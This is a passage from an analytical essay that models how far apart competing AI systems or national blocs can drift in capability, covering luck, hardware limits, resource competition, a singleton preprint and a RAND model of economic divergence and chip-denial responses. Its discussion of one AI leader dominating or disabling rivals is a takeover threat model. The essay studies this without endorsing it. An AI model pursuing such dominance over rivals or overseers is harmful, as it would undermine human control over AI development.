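Luck can also hide a difference in the systems' growth rates for a long time, because the effect of luck grows with the square root of time, while the effect of a lower growth rate grows in proportion to time. If the leader doubles every year on average and the follower's growth rate is 5% lower, the typical effect of luck at σ = 0.3 is larger than the effect of the slower growth for the first 150 years. If the follower's growth rate is 20% lower, luck has the larger effect for about nine years.

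The growth law determines what happens to a lead that arises by luck. If r is above 1, the lead keeps growing. At σ = 0.3, a month of random shocks typically puts one system about 12% ahead. Under the r = 2 law, a 12% lead becomes tenfold when the leader reaches 84, compared with 909 for a 1% lead. If r is below 1, leads fade, but more and more slowly as growth slows. With shocks of constant size, the spread still grows without limit, although it is about 40% smaller than at r = 1. A shared ceiling would eventually stop the spread from growing.

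The dispute over lumpy progress is partly a dispute about the size of these shocks. Suppose both systems make breakthroughs at random, independently and at the same average rate, and each breakthrough multiplies capability by the same factor. If it takes n breakthroughs to climb H orders of magnitude, the two systems' totals will typically differ by about √(2n) by then, and each breakthrough is worth H/n orders. The typical gap, in orders of magnitude, is therefore

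$$H\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

For a climb of six orders of magnitude, the typical ratio between the two systems' capabilities is about 480 with ten breakthroughs, 7 with 100, and 1.9 with 1,000. If Hanson is right that progress consists of many small steps, luck mostly averages out. If a handful of large ideas account for most of the progress, two systems that follow the same growth law from the same start will probably end up far apart, at least for a while. But this assumes that each system has to make every breakthrough itself, which is unlikely for ideas that rivals can read about or copy.

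## How hardware growth limits the gap

A system's effective compute depends on its hardware and on how efficient its software is. Breakthroughs, coordination and luck all affect software efficiency. Rival developers get much of their hardware from the same few manufacturers and cloud companies, so they share a source of growth even if they learn nothing from each other.

Write capability as A = S × C, where S is software efficiency and C is the amount of hardware. The capability ratio then has two factors:

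$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} = \frac{S_L}{S_F} \times \frac{C_L}{C_F}$$

If the leader's software is three times as efficient and it has twice as many chips, it is six times as capable.

Suppose both systems' hardware grows at the same rate, set by how fast the world builds chip factories and power plants. If both have ten times as many chips in three years, both become ten times as capable, so hardware growth doesn't directly change the ratio of their capabilities. It affects the ratio indirectly, through the AI researchers that run on those chips and improve the software.

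### More hardware as a faster clock

With AI systems as the research staff, the research equation is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} S^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

where λ reflects duplicated effort and β reflects how fast new ideas get harder to find. At every level of software, hardware multiplies the speed of research by the same factor, C^λ. More hardware therefore works like a faster clock. If both systems have the same hardware, their clocks agree, so the ratio between them at each level of software is the same as on fixed hardware. They just reach that level sooner.

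The lag in calendar time shrinks as hardware grows. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year and λ is 0.5, the clock speeds up by 58% a year, and a four-month lag shrinks to 2.6 months after one year.

If β is larger than λ, the solution is

$$S(t)^{\beta-\lambda} = S(0)^{\beta-\lambda} + (\beta-\lambda)\,\delta\int_0^t C(s)^{\lambda}\,ds$$

Only the first term on the right depends on where the system started, and it is constant. The second term grows linearly on fixed hardware, so an early software lead fades slowly. If hardware grows exponentially, so does the second term, and the lead fades much faster.

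For example, suppose λ = 0.5 and β = 1, both systems have the same hardware, and the leader's software starts out twice as efficient as the follower's. The follower's software initially grows at a rate that would double its efficiency every 8.3 months. On fixed hardware, the software ratio falls to 1.25 after five years and 1.14 after ten. If hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, the ratio falls to 1.08 after five years and 1.01 after ten.

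Hardware growth doesn't limit the gap if β is smaller than λ, because more hardware then only makes a small lead grow sooner. If β equals λ, the ratio between the two systems' software levels stays at its initial value no matter how much hardware grows.

### When one system has more hardware

Equal hardware is a special case, so let the leader have a constant multiple of the follower's. Its clock then always runs faster by a factor of (C_L/C_F)^λ. If β exceeds λ, the starting terms in the solution eventually stop mattering and the software ratio tends to

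$$\frac{S_L}{S_F} \to \left(\frac{C_L}{C_F}\right)^{\frac{\lambda}{\beta-\lambda}}$$

Multiplying by the hardware ratio gives the total:

$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} \to \left(\frac{C_L}{C_F}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\beta-\lambda}}$$

The exponent is always above 1, so the capability gap ends up larger than the hardware gap. To see why, follow a 1% hardware advantage around the loop. It adds 1% to capability directly. It also adds 1% to the research staff, which in the long run makes software λ/β percent better. (This is the return to research from before.) Better software enlarges the staff again, which adds another (λ/β)² percent, and so on. The contributions add up to

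$$1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta} + \left(\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)^2 + \dots = \frac{\beta}{\beta-\lambda}$$

With a return of one half, the sum is 2, so a twofold hardware advantage becomes a fourfold capability advantage. As β falls toward λ, the return approaches 1 and the sum grows without limit. If β is at most λ, each contribution is at least as large as the last, and the ratio grows without limit.

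The factor-of-ten claim therefore holds under this model exactly when β exceeds λ, the systems start within a factor of ten, and

$$\frac{C_L}{C_F} \le 10^{\,1-\lambda/\beta}$$

These conditions are enough because the ratio moves steadily from its initial value to its long-run value without overshooting. The hardware ratio may also vary over time, as long as it never exceeds the limit and the systems start with equal software.

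The table uses λ = 0.5 throughout. In the last three columns, the leader has twice the follower's hardware and starts with equal software. The follower's initial pace of research is the same as before.

| β | Largest hardware ratio allowed | Long-run capability ratio | Time to tenfold, fixed hardware | Time to tenfold, hardware growing 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 4 | never | never |
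| 0.75 | 2.2 | 8 | never | never |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 64 | 7.3 years | 3.2 years |
| 0.5 | 1 | no limit | 3.9 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.4 | none | no limit | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

In the last row, any difference in software would grow even if both systems had equal hardware. Growing hardware also makes the gap reach tenfold sooner in every row where it gets that large, because the speedup that erases an early software lead also makes a hardware advantage take effect earlier.

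A hardware advantage widens the gap much more than a small head start does. At β = 0.4, where the growth exponent is 1.1, a 1% lead takes 24 orders of magnitude of growth to become tenfold. If the leader has twice the hardware, its software has to improve only about 107-fold to reach a tenfold lead.

The real exponents are still uncertain, but they determine how much a hardware advantage widens the gap. Cunningham and colleagues put today's feedback at a bit less than 60% of the strength it would need to sustain an acceleration. If that fraction replaces λ/β, a twofold hardware advantage leads to a gap of at most about 5.7-fold. On Naam's estimate that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain an acceleration, the gap is only 2.2-fold to 2.4-fold. At Forethought's median return of 1.2 for fully automated research, the gap grows without limit.

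### If experiments are the bottleneck

So far, the equation includes hardware only as a way to run more AI researchers. But a shortage of chips for experiments could be a bottleneck of the kind discussed earlier, so Cunningham and colleagues treat experimental computing power as a separate input.

In the extreme case, experimental hardware alone sets the pace, and the equation becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

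A hardware advantage still improves software, but the better software no longer speeds up research. The series therefore stops after its second term, and the long-run exponent is 1 + λ/β instead of β/(β − λ). For a twofold hardware advantage and λ = 0.5, the capability ratio is 2.8 at β = 1, 3.6 at β = 0.6 and 4.8 at β = 0.4. In the last case, the ratio previously had no limit. With the same twofold advantage, the ratio stays within ten for any return to research (λ/β) up to about 2.3.

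A compute bottleneck would therefore do more than growing hardware to keep the two systems' capabilities close. The extreme case is unlikely to be exactly right, since more efficient software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, which restores some of the feedback. Still, Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, usually made against an intelligence explosion, also supports a small gap.

### How developers divide the hardware now

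The world's AI computing power is growing fast, though more slowly than three years ago. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI finds signs of a further slowdown, but they are statistically insignificant, and it suggests they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Total capacity, as opposed to new sales, grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to the November 2026 figure in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that total capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

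The leading developers have grown faster than that. OpenAI, the only one to have published its capacity over time, reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about 17-fold over those two years while its electrical power rose about ninefold, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

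The same source gives estimates of five developers' hardware at the end of 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. The last three columns show what OpenAI's hardware advantage over each of the others would lead to in the long run if the advantage stayed constant and λ were 0.5.

| Developer | Capacity (H100-equivalents) | OpenAI's hardware advantage | At β = 1 | At β = 0.75 | At β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
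| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | – | – | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.10 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 1.46 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 9.9 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 1.75 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 29 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 2.83 | 8.0 | 23 | 520 |

At β = 1, all five developers stay within a factor of ten of each other, but at β = 0.6, only Google DeepMind and Anthropic stay within a factor of ten of OpenAI. These calculations assume that the developers work in isolation and do equally good research, so they show how sensitive the outcome is to β and are not forecasts.

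The hardware estimates are uncertain. The 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from about 1 million to 2.5 million, so it may have been ahead of OpenAI. For Anthropic, the evidence conflicts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), an OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, which would make OpenAI's advantage about 1.4-fold. But OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and Anthropic $6.8 billion, a ratio of 2.4. Epoch AI suggests that the ratios may differ because Anthropic's growth came late in the year or because its chips are cheaper, and notes that OpenAI's figure for a competitor could be biased. At β = 0.75, an advantage of 1.4 leads to a gap of about 2.7-fold and an advantage of 2.4 to about 14-fold, so uncertainty about a single year's hardware is enough to leave open whether the gap exceeds tenfold.

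Total capacity also overstates the hardware in the research equation, which counts only what a developer gives to research. OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and serving customers in 2025. According to the analysis of Anthropic's stock market filing in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic spent at least 66% of its computing budget on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. If it had used the same share at the end of 2025, OpenAI's advantage in research hardware would have been only about 11%. A developer can partly offset a smaller fleet by giving a larger share of it to research, but it then has to turn customers away.

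### Whether the hardware ratio stays constant

The long-run formulas hold only if the hardware ratio is constant, and the ratio of OpenAI's computing capacity to Anthropic's has been falling. Epoch AI's estimates put it at about 1.85 at the end of 2024 and 1.46 a year later, though the two Anthropic figures come from different methods and the first has a wide margin of error. Spending suggests that the fall has continued. Epoch AI reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If capacity followed the same trends from the end of 2025, the two companies would have equal capacity after about 16 months, and the ratio of Anthropic's capacity to OpenAI's would then keep growing by a third every year.

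Any permanent difference in hardware growth rates removes the limit on the capability ratio, even if β is far above λ. If one system's yearly hardware growth factor is always a third larger than the other's, the hardware ratio alone passes ten after about eight years.

Such differences can't last forever, because all developers draw on the same world supply of chips. The five developers in the table used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Nvidia had sold over 13 million by then, and its chips make up a little over 60% of the total, which suggests a world total of roughly 20 million. If the five kept quadrupling their capacity each year while the world's grew 2.6-fold, they would be using all of it in a little under three years. Epoch AI expects that once the top developers take a much larger share, the pace of total chip production will constrain their growth more directly.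 A developer could then grow faster than the total only by taking share from others, which a leader may well be able to afford.

In the short run, contracts limit how much the hardware ratio can change. Anthropic usually books its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeded its supply in 2026, it bought another $5 billion of short-term capacity at a much higher price than under its long-term agreements, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A developer with enough money can therefore add some hardware quickly, but most of what it will use next year is already on order.

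The hardware gap between countries is much larger than the gap between American developers. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China, a ratio of about seven. Two isolated national systems with those shares would stay within a factor of ten only if the return to research were below about 0.14, but Epoch AI's lowest estimate for any kind of software is 0.8. If the United States and China do stay within a factor of ten, it must be because knowledge crosses the border or because neither country uses all its chips for one system.

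### Hardware as a limit on use

Hardware can also limit the gap in a simpler way. A developer may have a design for a very capable system but lack the chips, power or cooling to run it. The developer's usable capability is then the smaller of what its software would allow and what its hardware can support.

Suppose each unit of hardware can support at most 20 units of useful work, and the leader has 10 units of hardware and the follower 5. The leader's software would allow 10,000 units of work and the follower's 300, a ratio of about 33. But their hardware supports only 200 and 100 units, so the leader does only twice as much work. When hardware limits both systems, the gap in useful work equals the hardware ratio, however much their software differs. With equal hardware, they would do the same amount of work.

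Hardware growth limits the gap only if each unit of work needs some minimum amount of hardware that better software can't reduce. Otherwise, the leader's more efficient software would run more work on the same chips, which is how effective compute normally counts efficiency. The limit also hides a software gap without closing it. If the leader keeps improving its designs while it waits for chips, the whole gap can reappear when the chips arrive.

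*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* works through this limit for a single system. It defines two capability levels: artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a set of tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tasks. It assumes that ASI needs 100 times as much hardware as AGI, and that physical computing capacity grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, or about 28% annually. In its scenario of weakly self-amplifying improvement, software alone would reach AGI after 12.9 years and ASI 11.8 years later.

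The outcome depends on how much hardware is available when the software is ready for AGI. The paper considers three cases. The delays in the table follow from the paper's assumptions if software keeps to its original schedule.

| Hardware available, relative to what AGI needs | Delay to AGI | Delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times | none | none |
| 2 times | none | 3.8 years |
| 0.75 times | 1.2 years | 7.7 years |

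With eight times the necessary hardware, infrastructure stays ahead of software throughout. With twice the necessary amount, hardware runs short somewhere between AGI and ASI. With three quarters of the necessary amount, hardware already limits AGI. The paper presents these values as illustrations, not estimates of what AGI or ASI would need.

The assumed growth rate is far below the current rate of 2.6-fold a year. If capacity kept growing at the current rate, a hundredfold increase would take 4.8 years instead of 18, and hardware would not delay ASI in any of the three cases. But in another of the paper's scenarios, feedback is much stronger and software goes from AGI to ASI in less than six months. Even at the current growth rate, a developer that began with eight times the hardware it needed for AGI would then have to wait more than two years for the rest. Hardware is therefore most likely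 to delay ASI when software improves fastest, which is also when the gaps would otherwise be largest.

When two systems are both at this limit, the lag between them depends only on hardware. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its hardware has grown to match what the leader has now. If the leader has twice as much hardware, that takes 2.8 years at the paper's growth rate and about nine months at the current rate.

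Developers already run short of hardware. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic said in a filing that customer demand consistently exceeds the available computing power. This is evidence that hardware limits how many copies of a system can work at once, but not that Anthropic has designs it can't run, as in the paper's cases.

The limit also depends on memory and the speed of connections between chips, because running AI agents requires both. By Epoch AI's measure, which accounts for these, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. Two fleets of chips with equal raw computing power could therefore support quite different amounts of work.

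### Rapid software progress on fixed hardware

A software explosion could end before either system gets much new hardware. At the current rate, world computing capacity grows by less than 40% in four months. Each developer would then finish the explosion with roughly the chips it had at the start, and a shared rate of hardware growth would not limit the gap.

Whether this happens depends on which part of AI development speeds up first. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In each, AI does work that makes AI more capable, but the loops differ in how long an improvement takes to feed back. The table shows Forethought's very rough estimates of the chance that progress would accelerate if each loop ran by itself, setting aside human obstacles such as regulation.

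| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Chance of acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI developers | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research at chip designers, chipmakers and their equipment suppliers | Many months to fit new technology into factories and make a stock of chips | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining and transport | Years to build new factories | 80% |

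The software loop probably comes first because it is entirely virtual, AI developers can record their own work as training data, and tests give quick results. Chip research depends more on specialists who pass on their knowledge in person, and its experiments need physical equipment. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have improved slowly.

The delays matter because the same lag in months is a different number of rounds in each loop. A follower four months behind is more than one round behind in software. If a new chip factory takes two years to build, the same follower is only a sixth of a round behind in chip production. The slower loops also depend on companies that supply many developers. When a chipmaker uses AI to produce a better chip, both the leader and the follower can usually buy it. An explosion that needs all three loops should therefore keep two similar developers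 closer together than one driven by software alone.

Forethought reaches a similar conclusion about power. In a software explosion, the developer with the most chips and the best initial algorithms improves fastest, and one company could pull very far ahead if the explosion is large enough. If progress also needs better chip technology, it depends on firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. If progress needs more chip factories, influence also spreads to countries that can expand their industry quickly.

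But the last loop undermines the assumption that hardware growth is independent of the AI systems' capabilities. If two blocs of countries each build their own chips and robots, a more capable AI system gives its bloc more hardware, which makes the system more capable again, so the hardware ratio between the blocs becomes part of the feedback. Forethought puts the chance that all three loops together would eventually accelerate at about 90%. Its reasoning is that doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they can build more, and any improvement in the robots raises that rate further. Hardware growth would therefore widen the gap between blocs, though it would still limit the gap between two developers in the same bloc.

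The long delays may not last, either. Forethought doesn't rule out chip production that doubles within days, because fruit flies, brains included, can multiply that fast. A fly's brain is much less flexible than a computer chip, though. As a theoretical maximum, Forethought considers effective compute that doubles every day or so, about 100 times the recent rate. At that speed, a lag of just over three days would mean a tenfold gap in effective compute.

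Two of Forethought's scenarios show how the gap could depend on whether software progress slows before hardware growth speeds up. In the first, a software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude of improvement, and the hardware loops start slowly some time later. If both systems level off at the same software efficiency, the follower catches up in software during the pause, and the ratio between them falls to the hardware ratio. In the second, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chip design and factory building before software progress slows. A leader that shared those advances with chipmakers who supply everyone would also speed up its rival's hardware, but if it kept them for its own factories, it would add a growing hardware advantage to its software lead.

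## When the two systems compete for resources or attack each other

All the calculations so far assume that the follower keeps its own hardware and its own growth law, however far behind it falls. If each system's share of the hardware depends on which one is ahead, the follower slows down because it is behind, and the lead can grow even when self-improvement alone would not widen it.

### Resources that follow capability

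*The Singleton Attractor* (2026), a preprint by a single author, Langley, models agents that improve themselves while they compete for a shared pool of resources. It shows no sign of peer review. Each agent's share of the pool follows its capability raised to a power α (unrelated to the weight on labour in Forethought's simulations). For two systems, the leader's share is

$$s_L = \frac{A_L^{\alpha}}{A_L^{\alpha} + A_F^{\alpha}}$$

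and the follower gets the rest. If α is zero, they split the pool equally no matter how capable they are. If α is 1, a system that is twice as capable as its rival gets two thirds, and if α is 2, it gets four fifths. Langley argues that any initial lead then grows without limit, because the lead brings more resources, which speed up improvement, which increases the lead.

It is easy to check this with the power law from before. Suppose each system's speed of improvement is kA^r times its share of the pool. The leader's growth equation is then

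$$\frac{dA_L}{dt} = k\,s_L A_L^{r} = \frac{k\,A_L^{\,r+\alpha}}{A_L^{\alpha} + A_F^{\alpha}}$$

This two-system version and the numbers below are elementary derivations, not Langley's results.

The follower's equation has the same denominator, so at any moment the denominator slows both systems by the same factor. This changes how long they take to reach each level of capability, but not the ratio between them at that level. The ratio is the same as for two isolated systems with a growth exponent of r + α. The lead therefore widens if r + α is above 1, whereas without competition it widens only if r is above 1.

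With proportional sharing (α = 1), the lead widens for any positive r. The table shows how capable the leader must become before a 1% lead turns into a tenfold one, if the follower starts at 1. The exponent 1.05 is Forethought's median, and 0.8 represents feedback too weak to accelerate by itself.

| α | r = 0.8 | r = 1.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 10^48 |
| 0.1 | never | 10^16 |
| 0.5 | 260 million | 71,000 |
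| 1 | 3,400 | 710 |
| 2 | 93 | 67 |

At Forethought's median exponent, two systems stay close in capability for any amount of growth that physics allows if they are isolated. If they instead compete under proportional sharing, their capabilities differ by a factor of ten after less than three orders of magnitude of growth.

The effect is smaller if extra resources bring diminishing returns. If doubling the hardware speeds up research by a factor of only 2^λ, competition adds λα to the exponent instead of α. With Forethought's λ of 0.6, the 710 in the table becomes about 16,000, still far below 10^48.

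### A ceiling no longer brings the follower back

In isolation, the pair that starts out doubling every year with the leader 1% ahead keeps a capability ratio of 1.01 forever. If the two systems share a fixed pool of resources in proportion to capability, the leader is ten times as capable after about eight years, at 909 to the follower's 91. These are the same levels as in the isolated r = 2 example, because sharing the pool this way adds 1 to the original r of 1.

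This time the gap grows without limit. The leader ends up with almost the whole pool and its capability doubles every six months, while the follower's approaches a limit of 101. The lag, previously a constant five days, is undefined once the leader passes 101, because the follower never reaches the leader's level.

A physical system has a capability ceiling, which bounds the ratio under any rule for sharing resources, so Langley's conclusion that a lead grows without limit can't be literally true. But competition can make a large gap last much longer. Suppose the leader reaches a ceiling of one million after about 13 years, stops abruptly, and keeps its share of the resource pool. At that point the follower is at 101 and has about a ten-thousandth of the resources. The ratio then takes about 49,000 years to fall below ten, whereas it took only days in the isolated r = 2 example with the same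 ceiling.

That figure holds only if the pool never grows and the leader keeps hardware it no longer needs for research. If the pool began to grow 2.6-fold a year when the leader reached the ceiling, the follower would be back within a factor of ten of the leader after about 11 years. If the leader gave up half the pool, the follower would take about as long to reach the ceiling as the leader did. So a shared ceiling narrows the gap between two competing systems in a reasonable time only if the follower keeps or regains access to enough resources.

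### How strong is the evidence for a single winner?

In Langley's simulations with ten agents and no noise, the initial leader won all 200 trials. If all agents follow the same deterministic law, none can overtake another, so the equations guarantee that the initial leader wins, and the trials mainly test the code.

Noise of 0.05 or more overwhelmed a 1% lead. This fits the earlier calculation about luck, in which yearly shocks of that size typically move the ratio between two systems by about 7% in the first year, several times the initial lead. But noise doesn't keep the gap bounded if r + α is above 1, because the sharing rule amplifies a lead gained by luck just as it amplifies an initial lead. One of the two nearly identical systems still pulls away, but nobody can predict which.

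Langley also looked for the required acceleration in six real-world proxies and found no sign of it. He adds that the cap on capability in his simulations inflates the result. The preprint is more careful than his earlier account, *Godlike Causal Eventuality*, which he wrote as ninjahawk. There he called a single dominant agent "the inevitable long-run attractor" in any environment where agents can improve themselves.

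The missing acceleration is evidence against a runaway leader, but measuring r alone can't rule one out. In the two-system version above, a lead can widen at r = 0.8 if resources follow capability closely enough, so one would also have to measure α, which describes how closely they do. α may not be large in the short run, because developers book much of their hardware a year or more ahead. A company with large profits from another business can also buy chips even if its AI is mediocre, and a government can pay for them too. Over a decade, α could be much higher, since contracts would have expired and investors would have had time to choose between developers.

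### Feedback between rival economies

A richer model replaces the single sharing rule with several slower channels. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models two blocs of countries after one of them gets a head start in AI that can do any human job. He asks when a temporary lead becomes self-reinforcing, so that the follower can no longer restore the balance in any useful amount of time. The model tracks four gaps:

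- technology, or how good each bloc's AI systems are;
- deployment, or how much AI labour its economy uses;
- hardware, or how much AI it has the physical capacity to run;
- capital, which covers its other buildings and equipment.

Each gap is a difference of logarithms, so a gap of 0.69 means a ratio of two. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If the leader has twice the technology, 1.5 times the deployment and the same capital, its income is 2.2 times the follower's. Its higher productivity then attracts investment, and once capital has fully adjusted, its income is three times the follower's.

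The core of the model is a pair of equations. In simplified notation, with x for the technology gap and z for the deployment gap, they are

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = px + bz, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = cx + qz$$

after the initial head start has faded. If p is negative, the technology gap shrinks by itself as knowledge spreads. If p is positive, the leader's better AI helps it to build still better AI, which Sytsma treats as an intelligence explosion. The number q does the same job for deployment and is always negative in his simulations. The other two link the gaps: b is how much a bloc learns from using AI widely, and c is how much better technology encourages wider use.

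The two gaps close if both of these conditions hold:

$$p + q < 0 \quad \text{and} \quad pq > bc$$

The second condition can hold even when p and q are both negative, meaning each gap would close if the other were zero. The lead still grows if learning from use and the spread of better technology are together strong enough to outweigh the two catch-up rates. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel, and it can happen without an intelligence explosion.

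### Scarce hardware can help or hurt the follower

Sytsma distinguishes four cases, according to whether capital adjusts quickly or slowly and whether a shortage of hardware limits deployment.

| | Plentiful hardware | Scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Fast capital | Technology and deployment decide whether the gap grows | Extra income must not buy hardware too quickly |
| Slow capital | Same condition, but income diverges more slowly | Technology, hardware and capital must be stable together |

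When hardware is plentiful, slow investment can only delay the two systems' divergence. If the gaps in technology and deployment are growing, they keep growing no matter how long capital takes to follow.

With scarce hardware, a bloc can't use more AI than its chips can run, so the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap. Let m be how strongly a higher income speeds up the growth of hardware, and let w be the rate at which the hardware gap changes by itself, negative if it tends to close. With fast capital and a negative p, the gap closes if w + m is negative and

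$$p(w+m) > bm$$

In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, scarce hardware turns a growing lead into a shrinking one. He sets p, q and w to −0.15, b to 0.2, c to 0.4 and m to 0.05. If hardware were plentiful, pq would be 0.0225 and bc would be 0.08, so the lead would grow. With scarce hardware, the two sides of the last condition are 0.015 and 0.01, so the lead shrinks. But with a small increase in m, from 0.05 to just above 0.064, the leader's income would buy hardware fast enough for the lead to grow.

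A shortage of chips limits the gap only while both sides' supplies grow at similar rates. If the leader can use its earnings to buy a growing share of the chips, the shortage holds the follower back instead.

Each time the logarithmic gap between the systems doubles, the ratio of their capabilities is squared. A 10% lead becomes 21%, then 46%, then 114%, and after two more doublings the leader is 21 times as capable. In the scenario with plentiful hardware, one doubling takes about five years, so a system with a 1% lead would need around 40 years to become ten times as capable as the other. Even if divergence in this sense is certain, it can be too slow for anyone to notice for decades.

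### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. He drew most parameters independently from wide ranges, with every value in a range equally likely.

| Parameter | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback of technology gap (p) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Obsolescence of research; estimates of a software explosion |
| Self-feedback of deployment gap (q) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
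| Self-feedback of hardware gap (w) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time to build chip factories and data centres |
| Learning from use (b) | 0 to 1 | None |
| Effect of technology on use (c) | 0 to 1 | None |
| Effect of income on hardware (m) | 0.003 to 0.1 | Current spending up to wartime mobilisation |

He also varied how strongly scarce hardware limits deployment, and let each unit of AI labour be from one to 16 times as productive as a human worker. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months.

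| Head start | Gap closes, fast capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | Gap closes, slow capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 46% | 24% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 53% | 22% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 57% | 20% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 62% | 20% | 58% |

The "100-fold gap" columns give the share of runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. In the remaining runs, the gap was still growing but had not reached 100-fold, and the leader's income averaged only 1.3 times the follower's at the end. A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but hardly changed how often the gap closed, as expected if the feedback determines whether the gap grows or closes and the starting lead affects only the timing.

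Across all head starts, about half the runs ended with a 100-fold gap. Of these 2,024 runs, 1,942 (96%) had a positive p. In another 80, the gap came from the leader reinvesting its income in hardware, and in only two from the development flywheel. Flywheels rarely produced a gap that large by themselves because growing deployment usually ran into a hardware shortage first.

These percentages depend on the range Sytsma chose for p, so they shouldn't be read as the probability that one bloc will dominate. The range runs from −0.30 to 0.50, which makes five eighths of the draws positive. On that basis, about 2,500 runs had a positive p, and about 78% of them reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5% or 6% of the roughly 1,500 others. Someone who thought a positive p had only a 10% chance, and accepted everything else, would put the chance of a 100-fold gap at about 13% instead of 50%.

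The upper end of the range is a rough guess. Sytsma starts from software that doubles effective compute every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research quadruples this rate, adding about 4.2. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for technology in general and that a quarter of the speedup becomes a lasting gap. The result is about 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5. If only a tenth of the speedup became a lasting gap, the upper end would be about 0.2.

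The simulated blocs also start further apart than two nearly identical systems would. The head start widens the logarithmic gaps in technology, deployment and hardware by as much as 1 a year, so two years at the maximum rate can make the leader about seven times as good in any of them. Even six months at half that rate gives a lead of about 28%. If a technology gap grows with p = 0.25 and the other feedbacks are ignored, a 28% lead becomes 100-fold after about 12 years, but a 1% lead needs about 25 years, longer than the simulations run. For two nearly identical systems, the same parameters would therefore produce far fewer extreme gaps within 20 years.

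Sytsma's results also call for caution because he measures income, not the capability of AI systems. Two blocs could have equally good AI while one earned far more because it had more hardware and used AI more widely. He assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly and operate reliably, and he leaves out loss of control and most political responses. His equations are linear and their parameters constant, so a follower never tries harder to catch up, relative to the size of the gap, however far behind it falls.

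Sytsma notes that if catching up did get stronger as the gap widened, fewer leads would grow, and gaps that would otherwise grow without limit would end up very large but finite. Whether the limit could be as low as tenfold depends on how much faster a distant follower can grow. At p = 0.25, the leader's own feedback widens a tenfold technology gap by 0.58 a year on the logarithmic scale. The follower would need to gain at least that much each year by copying to hold the ratio at ten.

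### Intervening early or late

Sytsma also took the runs that ended in a 100-fold gap and let the follower respond when the leader's income first reached five times its own. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its hardware expansion. Under "ecosystem containment", the follower limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table shows how often each response prevented the 100-fold gap.

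| Response at a fivefold gap | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

Medium denial also delayed the 100-fold gap by almost five years on average in the cases that reached it without an explosion, but by less than a year in the cases with one. If a positive p drives the gap, restrictions on chips and markets mostly affect the consequences of the leader's progress without removing its source.

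Acting earlier helped. With an intelligence explosion, strong denial prevented about a quarter of the extreme outcomes if it began early, about twice as many as when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma concludes from such results that the timing of a response may matter more than its strength. The explosion cases fit that conclusion, but the cases without an explosion are less clear. In those, strong denial worked about equally well over a range of early starting points, while the difference between weak and strong denial at a fivefold gap was very large. These percentages also come from only about 80 runs.

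### Whether a small gap prevents domination

Even a bounded capability gap might not protect the follower. If a leader that is only slightly ahead can permanently disable its rival, the size of the gap hardly matters.

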